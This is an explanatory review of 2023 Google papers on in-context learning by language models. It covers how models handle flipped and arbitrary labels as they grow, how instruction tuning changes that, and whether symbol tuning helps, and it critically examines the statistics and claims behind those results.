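# Denny Zhou and Jerry Wei on in-context learning: model scale, flipped labels and symbol tuning

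## What was known by early 2023 about learning from examples in a prompt

In-context learning (ICL) is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. To build a classifier with ordinary machine learning, someone collects labelled data and runs a procedure that adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit the labels. In ICL, the user puts the labelled data in the prompt, and the model predicts what comes next. GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI presented in 2020, made the technique famous. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani explained in TechTalks' *AI scientists are studying the “emergent” abilities of large language models* (2022) that a user could specify a task with a description and "maybe five or so examples", and the largest models would do fairly well on some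 tasks.

In 2023 a group at Google published two papers on how models use such examples, both with Jerry Wei as first author. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, submitted in March) compared models of different sizes. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (Jerry Wei, Le Hou and colleagues, submitted in May) proposed a way to make models attend more to the examples. According to Wei's *Research Resume*, he joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, as a student researcher in November 2022 and studied computer science at Stanford until that December. Denny Zhou was a principal scientist at Google and had founded the Reasoning team in Google Brain, according to Google Research's *Denny Zhou* profile. Zhou's own page lists earlier work on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out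 intermediate steps before it answers.

Each paper has eleven authors, and seven names, including Zhou's, appear on both, so the findings belong to a team. Jerry Wei and Zhou alone signed the two Google blog posts that presented the work under the papers' titles, on 15 May and 13 July 2023. Jason Wei, a research scientist at Google Brain from 2020 to 2023, is a different person from Jerry Wei.

### One prompt, two ways to complete it

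Suppose a user wants to sort film reviews and types this:

```
A warm and very funny film. -> positive
Two hours I will never get back. -> negative
The cast is superb. -> positive
I walked out before the end. ->
```

Each of the three completed lines is an exemplar, meaning an input with its label. A competent model finishes the last line with "negative", and it could reach that answer in two ways.

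The words "positive" and "negative" appear countless times in the model's training data, and the model associates them with praise and complaint. This association is its semantic prior. A model that relies on the prior needs the exemplars only to identify the kind of answer the user wants, and it could complete the prompt correctly even if some of their labels were wrong. Alternatively, the model could use the exemplars to work out the input-label mapping, the rule that determines which label each kind of review gets. Such a model would do just as well if the labels were "foo" and "bar".

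With ordinary labels both routes lead to the same answer, so a high score on a sentiment test doesn't distinguish them. If models only apply priors, exemplars can call up only tasks that the model already knows. If models learn mappings, a prompt could teach a task that is absent from the training data or contradicts it. Jerry Wei and colleagues reviewed earlier work in the March 2023 paper and called the evidence mixed.

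### Exemplars with random labels

The most direct evidence for semantic priors came from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, on subjects such as sentiment, paraphrase and hate speech. For each dataset they compared three prompts: one without exemplars, one with 16 correctly labelled exemplars, and one with exemplars labelled at random from the possible answers. Random labels contain no rule, so a system that took its rule from the exemplars alone would have done no better than guessing.

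Min and colleagues tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They ran each model in two ways, so they refer to twelve models. The "direct" method picks the label that the model finds most likely given the input. The "channel" method picks the label that makes the input text most likely. They repeated the test with five different draws of prompt examples for most models, but because of cost they used only three draws and six datasets for GPT-3 and another large model.

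Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and prompts with random labels still beat prompts without exemplars. Labels that were always wrong also often lowered performance only slightly. With these labels, MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large with extra training on prompts containing exemplars, kept 92% of the benefit of exemplars in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97% in multiple choice but lost nearly ten points in classification.

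So what were the exemplars good for? Min and colleagues removed their other features one at a time:

- When they replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they tried.
- When they used random English words as labels, direct models lost 5 to 16 points, while channel models lost 2 at most.
- When they broke up the pairing of inputs with labels, by showing only one or the other, the benefit of exemplars largely vanished.

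On this account, exemplars mostly show what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to lay them out, while the rule linking inputs to answers comes from the model. Min and colleagues concluded that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning means picking up that rule from the exemplars. They allowed that the models do learn under a looser definition that includes adapting to a format and a set of answers.

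The averages hide some exceptions. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points with random labels on a dataset of financial news, and Min and colleagues acknowledged a later paper by Kim and colleagues (2022) in which negated labels substantially lowered classification performance. Random labels can show that a model doesn't need the mapping, but not that it is unable to follow one, because they contain no consistent mapping. Labels that are always wrong come closer to testing that, at least where there are only two possible answers. But Min and colleagues' results for them come from MetaICL and GPT-J, which are much smaller than GPT-3.

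### Finding a known task

A theory from the year before fits the random-label result well. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start with the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody trained it to learn from examples. Xie and colleagues explain this by the fact that ordinary documents are coherent. A short biography tends to run from name to nationality to occupation, so a model has to infer what kind of document it is processing to predict the text well. They call this hidden property a concept. When a prompt lists several names and nationalities, the model infers the concept that the examples share in the same way.

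In symbols, the model's prediction is an average over concepts, each weighted by how probable the prompt makes it:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

This is Bayesian inference, in which the prior is how common each concept was in training and the exemplars are the evidence. Xie and colleagues proved when the evidence outweighs the prior for an artificial language in which each concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that generates text. For any rival concept $\theta$ and the true concept $\theta^*$, let $r_n(\theta)$ be the logarithm of the ratio of the prompt's probability under $\theta$ to its probability under $\theta^*$, divided by the number of exemplars $n$. The ratio is then $\exp(n\,r_n(\theta))$. If $r_n(\theta)$ converges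 to a negative value for every rival, these ratios shrink exponentially as exemplars are added, and the posterior probability concentrates on $\theta^*$.

For that to happen, each exemplar must provide more information about the concept than the prompt's unnatural format obscures. The format is unnatural because real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on synthetic text of this kind, and the networks showed ICL. Larger networks were better at it even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones, which the theory doesn't explain.

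The theory assumes that the prompt's concept is already among those in the training distribution, so exemplars only select among tasks the model has already learned. If so, a model could follow reversed labels only if it had already learned something like "give the opposite answer". The theory can't show whether a real language model has learned this.

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian reading of in-context learning. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* reports an objection from Gabriel Poesia that a Bayesian predictor may make the fewest possible errors, but a model that does equally well need not work the same way. Ferenc Huszár objected that the proof makes very strong assumptions about how the task relates to the training text. Later evidence counts against the literal version of the theory. *AutoElicit*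 (2024) cites work in which language models violated the martingale property, roughly the requirement that a forecast should not drift on average as the forecaster adds data drawn from the forecast itself. A Bayesian learner satisfies this property whenever the order of the data doesn't matter.

### Fitting a rule on the spot

The best evidence on the other side came from networks trained without any language. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, on prompts made of numerical input-output pairs. Every prompt used a new linear function $f(x)=w^{\top}x$, with the weights $w$ drawn at random, and the network had to predict $f$ at a new point. Semantic priors can't help with this task because the numbers have no meaning outside the prompt.

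In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues asked how transformers solve such problems. Zhou and the Stanford researcher Tengyu Ma were two of the paper's three joint advisers. The group first proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out one step of gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, or one update of ridge regression, which fits a line while penalising large weights. A transformer with more layers can carry out more steps.

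The group also trained transformers and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods, because a proof that a network can run an algorithm doesn't show that training will produce such a network. On problems with eight input dimensions and no noise, the predictions of a 16-layer transformer closely matched those of ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear function. This held even with fewer than eight exemplars, when many functions fit the data perfectly and least squares selects the one with the smallest weights. When the group added noise to the labels, the best match was ridge regression with the penalty derived from Bayesian statistics.

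The method changed with the number of layers. Single-layer transformers came closest to one step of gradient descent, although the match was poor. Those with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares. The group also trained small auxiliary networks on the transformer's internal states, and could recover quantities that a regression algorithm would compute on the way to a prediction, including the fitted weights. They called this last evidence preliminary.

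These transformers learned a mapping from exemplars, but they had been trained only on linear regression prompts, and Akyürek and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether language models do anything similar. Their result does not really contradict that of Xie and colleagues, since both describe a learner that starts with a prior over possible tasks and narrows it down. This narrowing looks like recognition when the possible tasks are kinds of document, and amounts to fitting a regression when they are all the linear functions. Much therefore depends on how wide a range of tasks a language model can draw on, which neither paper measured. Ma co-wrote both papers, as well as the two 2023 papers from Google.

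### Instruction tuning and emergent abilities

By 2023 many language models had also gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on a large mixture of tasks phrased as instructions. A typical item pairs a question about the sentiment of "This movie is great" with the answer "Positive". Google had applied the method to PaLM, its family of models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and called the result Flan-PaLM. Zhou co-authored that work with many others.

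Instruction tuning makes models better at ordinary ICL, but Wei and Zhou point out that it was unclear why. The labels in the training data are natural language, so tuning could strengthen either the use of semantic priors or the learning of mappings from inputs to labels. Min and colleagues suspected that instructions, like exemplars, bring out an ability the model already has. Their result for MetaICL was consistent with this. MetaICL had been trained with exemplars more than any other model they tested, and its performance fell by less than one point when the labels were random.

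*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues including Zhou, defines an ability as emergent when large models have it and smaller ones lack it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Performance stays near chance as models grow, then climbs well above it past some size. The paper's standard example is arithmetic, where GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit additions right until they reached 13 billion parameters. GPT-3 also did no better than chance, when given a single exemplar, on a test of which sense of a word a sentence uses. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but PaLM, with a similar design and 540 billion parameters, beat chance.

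The definition describes a pattern across the models tested, without explaining it or fixing a threshold. Jason Wei and colleagues expected the threshold to move with better training data. They also warned that the choice of score can produce a jump. If only an exactly right answer counts, steady improvement doesn't show in the score until it is nearly complete. On six tasks, they found that small models were already assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. They thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, since jumps also appear in classification tasks. The question of scoring later grew into a dispute over whether emergence is real.

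The definition offered a possible way to reconcile the conflicting ICL results. Learning a mapping from exemplars might itself be an ability that the smaller models lacked. The largest model in the random-label experiments was GPT-3, and the largest PaLM model has three times as many parameters.

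## March 2023: tests with flipped and unrelated labels

To separate the semantic prior from the input-label mapping, Wei and Zhou and nine co-authors changed the labels on the exemplars. In one setup they flipped the labels, so that the prior and the mapping lead to opposite answers. In the other, which they called semantically-unrelated label ICL (SUL-ICL), they replaced "negative" with "foo" and "positive" with "bar", so that the label words give no hint of the task. The film reviews from the earlier example would look like this:

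| Labels | "A warm and very funny film." | "Two hours I will never get back." | Answer to "I walked out before the end." if the model follows the exemplars | Answer if it follows the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| Flipped | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| Unrelated | bar | foo | foo | none |

Wei, Zhou and their colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 7 March 2023 and revised it a day later. It doesn't seem to have appeared at a peer-reviewed venue. As of its last update in April 2024, the *Jerry W. Wei* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed the symbol tuning paper at the conference EMNLP 2023 but this one only as a preprint. dblp's separate entry for the paper names no venue either. A conference paper with nearly the same title, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* by Shi,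 Wei and colleagues (2024), is by a different team.

### Tasks, models and sampling error

The team used seven standard datasets:

- SST-2: sentiment in film reviews
- SUBJ: subjective and objective sentences
- TREC: types of question
- QQP: duplicate questions
- RTE: whether one text follows from another
- FP: sentiment in financial news
- ETHOS: hate speech

By default, each prompt contained 16 exemplars per class, or 32 for a two-class task and 96 for TREC, which has six classes. The prompts included no instructions. An exemplar was a line such as "Input: trashy time" followed by "Output: Negative Sentiment".

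The 18 models came from five families. OpenAI's were GPT-3, InstructGPT (trained further to follow instructions) and Codex (trained on computer code). Google's were PaLM and Flan-PaLM, each in three sizes. PaLM allows the cleanest comparison, because its three models differ in size but not in training data or procedure.

To save money the team tested each model on 100 items per task, with a fresh draw of exemplars for each item. They argued that their questions concerned general behaviour more than small differences. With 100 items, the standard error of a score near 50% is

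$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}}=0.05,$$

or five percentage points. A single score could therefore easily be off by ten points, and the difference between two models on one task has a standard error of about seven. Averages over five or six tasks are firmer, with a standard error of about two points. None of this covers the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

### Flipped labels

The team flipped labels only in the exemplars and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the flipped labels scores low. If a model has accuracy $a$ with regular labels and reverses every answer, its accuracy becomes $1-a$. For example, 80% would fall to 20%. Accuracy below 50% indicates that the exemplars have overridden the model's prior.

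They flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all. In a task with two classes, flipping half the labels is equivalent to assigning them at random, so the experiment by Min and colleagues is one point on this scale. The team left out TREC because its six classes have no natural opposites. For PaLM, they also left out RTE because its prompts were too long.

With all labels flipped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its original answers would have given 9.7%. (In their May 2023 blog post, Wei and Zhou attribute the same fall to code-davinci-002, a Codex model.) PaLM's accuracy fell to 31%. The accuracy of smaller models barely changed, and many stayed above 50% even when every exemplar was wrong. The GPT-3 models ended up at chance, but none fell clearly below it. The team concluded from this pattern that overriding a semantic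 prior is an emergent ability.

Sampling error can't explain falls of this size. A flat line for a small model is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the task even with correct labels. If $a$ is 50%, then $1-a$ is 50% too, so following the flipped labels wouldn't change its score. Even davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, did no better than guessing on QQP and RTE with correct labels, while the largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80% on both. Wei, Zhou and their co-authors think GPT-3's poor performance is probably why it didn't show the pattern on most tasks.

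One of the tasks, SUBJ, is also an exception. Accuracy on it fell in every model of every family as the team flipped more labels, including the smallest models, so a small model can follow flipped labels on at least one task. The team couldn't explain why. The prior may be weak there because "subjective sentence" is a less familiar label than "positive", but they didn't test that.

### Unrelated labels

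When the labels are "foo" and "bar", a score above chance means that the model has learned something from how inputs and labels are paired. Switching from regular to unrelated labels reduced accuracy much more for small models than for large ones. Extra exemplars also helped large models more than small ones.

The averages hide big differences between tasks. RTE and ETHOS show the sharpest jumps, here with eight exemplars per class:

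- **RTE.** PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B were near chance, while PaLM-540B was well above it. Among the Codex models, code-cushman-001 and code-davinci-001 were near chance, and code-davinci-002 scored above 80%.
- **ETHOS.** The Codex models behaved the same way. PaLM's jump came earlier, between 8 and 62 billion parameters.

On four of the seven tasks (SST-2, TREC, SUBJ and FP), even small models could beat guessing without many exemplars, so large size wasn't necessary for learning what "foo" and "bar" stood for. Larger models often did it better, though. In a side experiment with InstructGPT, the smallest model, text-ada-001, scored 80% on film reviews with unrelated labels, and the next larger model scored 91%.

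However, what these small models learned transferred poorly between datasets. The team repeated the film-review test with exemplars from SST-2 and test items from Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews, and then swapped the two sets. Text-ada-001 fell to 54% and 44%, while text-davinci-001 stayed at 92% or above in both directions.

Comparing the two setups also helps show whether small models can't learn the reversed mapping or learn it and still answer from the prior, which the flipped-label test alone leaves open. On film reviews, text-curie-001 got 94% of items right with "foo" and "bar". With flipped labels it scored 74 points lower, counting answers that followed the flip as correct. It could learn a mapping between reviews and arbitrary words, but it rarely used one that contradicted the ordinary meaning of the labels. Nothing in the prompt shows whether odd labels are a new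 rule or a series of mistakes, so the data don't establish that a model like this one is "unable to override" its prior.

Several checks suggest that the choice of "foo" and "bar" as labels mattered little to the largest models' results. Code-davinci-002 did about as well with numbers, letters or names of fruit, and usually when the team swapped the two labels within a pair. Five other prompt layouts gave similar results. Wording that hinted at the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment" in place of "Input" and "Output", lowered the smallest Codex model's score but barely changed the largest's. This fits the idea that familiar words make small models rely more on their priors. The team also tried two other tasks, QNLI and WSC, but dropped them because even the largest models did badly with any labels, so the seven tasks in the tests were selected from those that large models can do.

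The team also tested scrambled inputs, replacing a growing share of the words in each prompt with other words from the same prompt. Small models generally fell to chance accuracy when 25% to 50% of the words were replaced, and large models usually did at 75% to 100%. With every word replaced, code-davinci-002 and PaLM-540B did no better than guessing on almost every dataset. The team did not explain why TREC was an exception.

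They presented this as a sanity check, but it also bears on what "learning a mapping" means here. When the labels are unrelated to the task, the inputs still carry their usual meaning. A model can still tell praise from complaint because it learned that distinction in training, so the exemplars only have to show which word goes with which side. For a two-way task, that is one bit of information. Flipped labels require no more than that, although the model must override the usual meaning of the words. This goes beyond the account of Min and colleagues, since the model does take the pairing from the prompt. It falls well short of learning a new task, and it is compatible with the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which exemplars select among concepts the model already has.

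### Linear classification

To test mappings outside language, the team used lists of numbers. For each problem in $N$ dimensions they drew a random vector of coefficients $a$ and a random point $p$, and set the threshold $t=\langle a,p\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. A point $x$ belongs to the positive class if

$$\langle a,x\rangle=a_1x_1+\dots+a_Nx_N>t.$$

The prompt listed 16 points from each class, with points above the threshold labeled "Bar" and the rest labeled "Foo". The model had to label a new point without being given the equation or the threshold.

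In 16 dimensions, code-davinci-002 scored 69% on 100 items, which is 19 points and almost four standard errors above chance. No smaller Codex model beat chance by more than nine points. The gap between the largest model and the smaller ones is less certain, because a gap of only ten points would be about one and a half standard errors. Results with other numbers of dimensions somewhat strengthen the case for a gap, since code-davinci-002 stayed above chance up to 64 dimensions, while the smaller Codex models fell to chance at around 16.

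PaLM gave a different result. All three PaLM models could do the task in eight dimensions, and the 540-billion-parameter model was hardly better than the one with 8 billion. The team couldn't compare the two families on harder problems because prompts with more dimensions would have been too long for PaLM. No model in either family beat an off-the-shelf support vector machine, a standard classification method much older than language models.

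Wei, Zhou and their colleagues write in the abstract that "large-enough language models can even perform linear classification". They are more careful in the appendix, where they write that size alone doesn't necessarily give a model this ability, and that the largest Codex model must have differed from the others in some other, unknown way.

The task may also be easier than it looks. All coordinates were whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the published procedure appears to draw the coefficients the same way, which would make them all positive. Points with large coordinates would then tend to fall above the threshold, so a model could beat chance by associating "Bar" with large numbers, without estimating the coefficients.

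### Instruction tuning

The team compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, to see what instruction tuning strengthens. With unrelated labels, Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points on average and nearly matched PaLM-62B. With flipped labels, each Flan-PaLM model followed the flip less than the PaLM model of the same size on every dataset tested, and no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance even when all the labels were wrong. The team concluded that instruction tuning helps models learn mappings from inputs to labels but strengthens their use of priors more.

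The first half of this conclusion has weaker support. Flan-PaLM improved on SST-2, QQP, RTE and ETHOS, but on SUBJ PaLM-8B beat Flan-PaLM-8B by 23 points. Jason Wei's earlier Flan model was tuned on SST-2, RTE and QQP, among other datasets (*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021). If Flan-PaLM's much larger tuning collection also included them, the model had already been trained on three of the four tasks on which it improved. SUBJ was not in its tuning data, according to the later symbol tuning paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues. The better scores with "foo" and "bar" could then come from earlier training on the same tasks, without any general improvement in learning from exemplars.

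Tuning on the same datasets could also explain the flipped-label result, since a model tuned on a dataset's correct labels should be less likely to follow flipped ones. But Flan-PaLM also resisted flipped labels on SUBJ, which it had not been tuned on, so direct practice can't be the whole explanation.

The accuracy scores also don't distinguish wrong labels from answers outside the permitted labels. With unrelated labels and one exemplar per class, Flan-PaLM scored close to 0% on most datasets, far below guessing, but it recovered with two or more. The team suspected that it was answering with something other than "Foo" or "Bar". In the flipped-label test, small models also sometimes gave invalid answers, for instance by trying to answer a QQP question instead of labelling it, so a low score in that test can include invalid answers as well as reversed ones.

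Text-davinci-002 poses a bigger difficulty for the general claim. It belongs to the instruction-tuned InstructGPT family, yet it is the paper's most striking example of a model that follows flipped labels. The team didn't compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 to measure the effect of tuning. OpenAI's method also differed from Google's. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that people had given top marks. Flan-PaLM's loss of flexibility may therefore result from Google's mixture of tasks with natural-language labels rather than from instruction tuning in general.

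### Whether size explains the differences

The paper's title attributes the differences to size, but OpenAI had not published the sizes of the models it offered through its programming interface. For GPT-3, the team relied on estimates by EleutherAI, an open research group that ran the models on standard tests and compared their scores with those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Ada, babbage, curie and davinci matched the versions with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, respectively. EleutherAI called this evidence suggestive but not "ironclad". InstructGPT and Codex had no public figures, and the team assumed that each family's models were in order of increasing size.

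Ye and colleagues report that OpenAI built text-davinci-001 on davinci and text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, whose training data included billions of lines of source code. The last step in the InstructGPT series, from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002, therefore changed the base model and the training data, whether or not it also changed the size. Because text-davinci-002 was built on code-davinci-002, the two models' results are not independent evidence.

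Davinci, at an estimated 175 billion parameters, is nearly three times as large as PaLM-62B, yet it didn't follow flipped labels, and on many tasks it lost more accuracy with unrelated labels than the smaller GPT-3 models did. The team counted every GPT-3 model as "small" because they all behaved alike. This makes the argument partly circular, since the claim that only large models override their priors can't fail if a large model that doesn't do so counts as small. The appendix also uses size labels inconsistently, listing text-curie-001 as medium-sized in one experiment and large in another.

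Without the OpenAI models, the evidence that size matters comes from three PaLM models. Their results support an effect of size on flipped labels, and on RTE and ETHOS with unrelated labels. An accuracy of 31% over five tasks is about nine standard errors below chance. But three sizes are too few to locate a threshold, and the same models showed no effect of size on linear classification. The PaLM results show that a larger model with the same training can follow exemplars that a smaller one doesn't, while the davinci result shows that having many parameters isn't enough.

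### "True symbolic reasoning"

At the end of the paper, Wei, Zhou and their co-authors call the ability to map inputs to many kinds of labels "a form of true symbolic reasoning" that works for arbitrary symbols. The experiments don't support a claim that broad, because although the labels were arbitrary, the largest models failed on the language tasks once the inputs lost their meaning. Symbolic reasoning usually means applying rules to symbols whatever they stand for, so it should depend much less on whether the inputs are meaningful.

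In the blog post two months later, Wei and Zhou wrote only of "a form of reasoning" in which models can "potentially" learn mappings for arbitrary symbols. That month, Wei and colleagues also described the flipped-label result more modestly in the symbol tuning paper, saying that pretrained models could follow such labels "to some extent". The blog post still called both abilities emergent and left out the linear classification test.

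## May 2023: symbol tuning

In the March experiments, Flan-PaLM followed flipped labels less than PaLM did. Two months later, Wei and colleagues described a feature of instruction-tuning data that could explain this. Both the instruction and label words such as "Positive" reveal the task, so a model can answer correctly without learning to use the exemplars.

For symbol tuning, the team deleted the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so only the exemplars showed which symbol belonged to which kind of input.

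Min, Lewis and colleagues had already tried part of the idea in *MetaICL* (2021). They left out instructions when they trained the MetaICL model used in the random-label experiments, and in a side experiment they replaced the label words in the training data with random English words. The model's score on tasks with replaced labels rose from 30.1 to 43.5, while its score with the original labels fell from 43.4 to 40.7. Wei and his co-authors applied the idea to much larger models with many more symbols, and tested the resulting models on flipped labels and algorithmic tasks. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) adapts MetaICL's training scheme to learning new words from a few uses.

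### The procedure

1. The team collected 22 public classification datasets, covering sentiment, paraphrase, topic and other tasks. They took at most 25,000 examples from each, or 291,693 in all.
2. For each training prompt they drew between 2 and 10 exemplars per class and one of ten layouts, such as "Input: … Output: …" or "X = … Y = …". They left out any instruction.
3. They replaced each label with a random symbol from a set of about 30,000, and used the same symbol for that label throughout the prompt. The set contained integers of up to four digits, strings of one to three letters, and common English words.
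4. They trained the model to produce the right symbol for a final input.

In one of the published prompts, from the film-review dataset SST-2, "1132" stands for "positive" and "peter" for "negative". With the kind of reviews used earlier, a short prompt with these labels looks like this:

```
Input: A warm and very funny film.
Label: 1132
Input: Two hours I will never get back.
Label: peter
Input: The plot makes no sense.
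Label: peter
Input: The cast is superb.
Label: 1132
Input: I walked out before the end.
Label:
```

The right answer is "peter". Memorizing that "peter" means "negative" wouldn't help the model, because the next prompt has different symbols.

The team tuned all three sizes of Flan-PaLM, along with Flan-cont-PaLM-62B, whose base model Google had trained on 1.3 trillion tokens (pieces of words) instead of 780 billion. The 540B model got 1,000 steps of symbol tuning and the others got 4,000. Google's instruction tuning had taken 21,000 steps for the 540B model and 40,000 for the 8B and 62B models, with the same batch sizes. Each step of symbol tuning covered 32 sequences of at most 2,560 tokens, so 4,000 steps come to at most 328 million tokens, about 0.04% of PaLM's original training data.

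Wei and colleagues list three limitations. Symbol tuning needs a fixed set of labels, and the team didn't know how to replace free-form answers with symbols. They also tested only one family of models, and only after instruction tuning.

### Four kinds of prompt

The team tested the models on eleven classification datasets that neither symbol tuning nor instruction tuning had included. The tasks included identifying stances on abortion in tweets, unfair terms of service, and legal sentences that overrule earlier decisions. Some were close to tasks in the tuning data, such as detecting hate speech in tweets, which resembles the tuning task of detecting offensive language in tweets.

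Each test prompt had four exemplars per class. The team varied whether the prompt included an instruction and whether its labels were relevant. They took the irrelevant labels from about 270,000 symbols kept out of training. The table gives average accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model | Relevant labels, instruction | Relevant labels, no instruction | Unrelated labels, instruction | Unrelated labels, no instruction |
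|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| Flan-cont-PaLM-62B | 77.3 → 78.9 | 70.3 → 74.5 | 56.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 62.1 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Each dataset had only 50 to 100 test items, so an average in this table has a standard error of about two points. The gains with unrelated labels are well above that for most models, unlike most of the gains with relevant labels.

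Symbol tuning lowered the 8B model's score with relevant labels by 6.3 points when the prompt had an instruction and by 7.3 when it didn't. The team suspected that a small model overfits to the symbols and stops using what it knows about ordinary labels. A control experiment supports this explanation only for the loss without an instruction. The team gave each Flan-PaLM model the same number of extra steps of ordinary instruction tuning. This alone lowered the 8B model's score with relevant labels and an instruction from 63.9 to 59.9, which accounts for most of the 6.3-point loss. Without an instruction, the control model still scored 61.3, so the symbol-tuned model's fall to 54.3 seems to come from the symbols.

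Some of the improvement with unrelated labels may come from the model simply learning that an odd string can be an answer. One task asks whether an organization is a company, a university or a research institute. With an instruction and unrelated labels, Flan-PaLM-8B got 12% right, far below the 33% expected from guessing. It had probably answered with something other than the permitted symbols, and in March the team had suspected Flan-PaLM of doing the same. But learning to choose a permitted symbol can only raise a model to chance. After symbol tuning, the 540B model scored 94% on the overruling task and 92% on detecting complaints in tweets, with neither an instruction nor relevant labels, and it could reach those scores only by using the pairing of inputs with labels.

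Those two tasks also account for almost all of the 540B model's average gain in this hardest setting. It improved by 28 points on overruling and 30 on complaints, while the changes on the other nine tasks nearly cancelled out. Its accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences fell from 77% to 60%.

### The claimed tenfold saving

Wei and colleagues also wrote in their July 2023 blog post that symbol tuning effectively cuts the computation needed to run a model by about a factor of ten. When prompts used unrelated labels and included an instruction, the symbol-tuned 8B model scored 58.2, against 57.0 for the ordinary 62B model, and the symbol-tuned 62B model scored 71.4, against 70.7 for the ordinary 540B model. The larger model in each pair has eight or nine times as many parameters, and the computation needed to run a model rises roughly in proportion to its size.

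These differences are smaller than the sampling error, so the models are about equal. Also, only the smaller model in each pair had extra training. With the same number of extra steps of instruction tuning, the larger models reached 59.9 and 73.6, slightly ahead of the smaller symbol-tuned ones.

The saving disappears for the 8B model when labels are relevant. With relevant labels and an instruction, the symbol-tuned 8B model scored 57.6, against 74.3 for the ordinary 62B model. Someone who can choose the labels will usually choose relevant ones, so the claimed saving applies to prompts that most users have little reason to write.

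### Lists and binary strings

If symbol tuning strengthens learning from exemplars in general, it should help with rules unrelated to classifying text. The team tested this on two sets of tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. In the list function tasks, the model is given four pairs of number lists and must apply the rule that links each pair, such as removing the last element, to a new list. The team used the twenty of these tasks on which people had been most accurate. The Turing concept tasks involve rules for strings of zeros and ones, such as swapping the two digits.

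| Model | List functions: before | After more instruction tuning | After symbol tuning | Turing concepts: before | After more instruction tuning | After symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 19.2 | 23.1 | 37.4 | 17.6 | 16.5 | 32.9 |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 56.1 | 56.3 | 67.2 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 76.5 |
| Flan-cont-PaLM-62B | 54.7 | 65.0 | 70.2 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 69.5 | 68.9 | 73.1 | 63.5 | 61.2 | 68.2 |

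Symbol tuning beat the control in every row, but by varying amounts. For Flan-cont-PaLM-62B, more instruction tuning alone raised the list function score from 54.7 to 65.0, while symbol tuning raised it to 70.2, so about two thirds of the gain came from extra training of any kind. This matters for a second claim of a tenfold saving, which is based on comparing this model's 70.2 with the ordinary 540B model's 69.5.

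The gains shrink for the largest model, to 3.6 points on list functions and 4.7 on Turing concepts. All the Turing concept scores match fractions of 85, which suggests 85 test items. If so, a gain of 4.7 points is four more correct answers, which is less than one standard error. In the blog post, Wei and colleagues give the average improvements as 18.2% and 15.3% without naming a model. Those figures are the 8B model's gains in percentage points, which were the largest of any model on each set of tasks.

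More than four fifths of the 8B model's gain on list functions came from six of the twenty tasks. In two of them the correct output is the same list every time, and in the other four it is the first or last element of the input. The model's accuracy on one of the constant-output tasks rose from 19% to 88%, but it improved little or not at all at reversing a list or doubling each element. So the model became much better at finding an answer that was already in the prompt, which is close to what symbol tuning trains it to do. The scores give much less evidence that it learned to work out new procedures.

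The 62B model also improved on some harder rules. For example, its accuracy at adding a copy of the first element to the front of a list rose from 13% to 47%.

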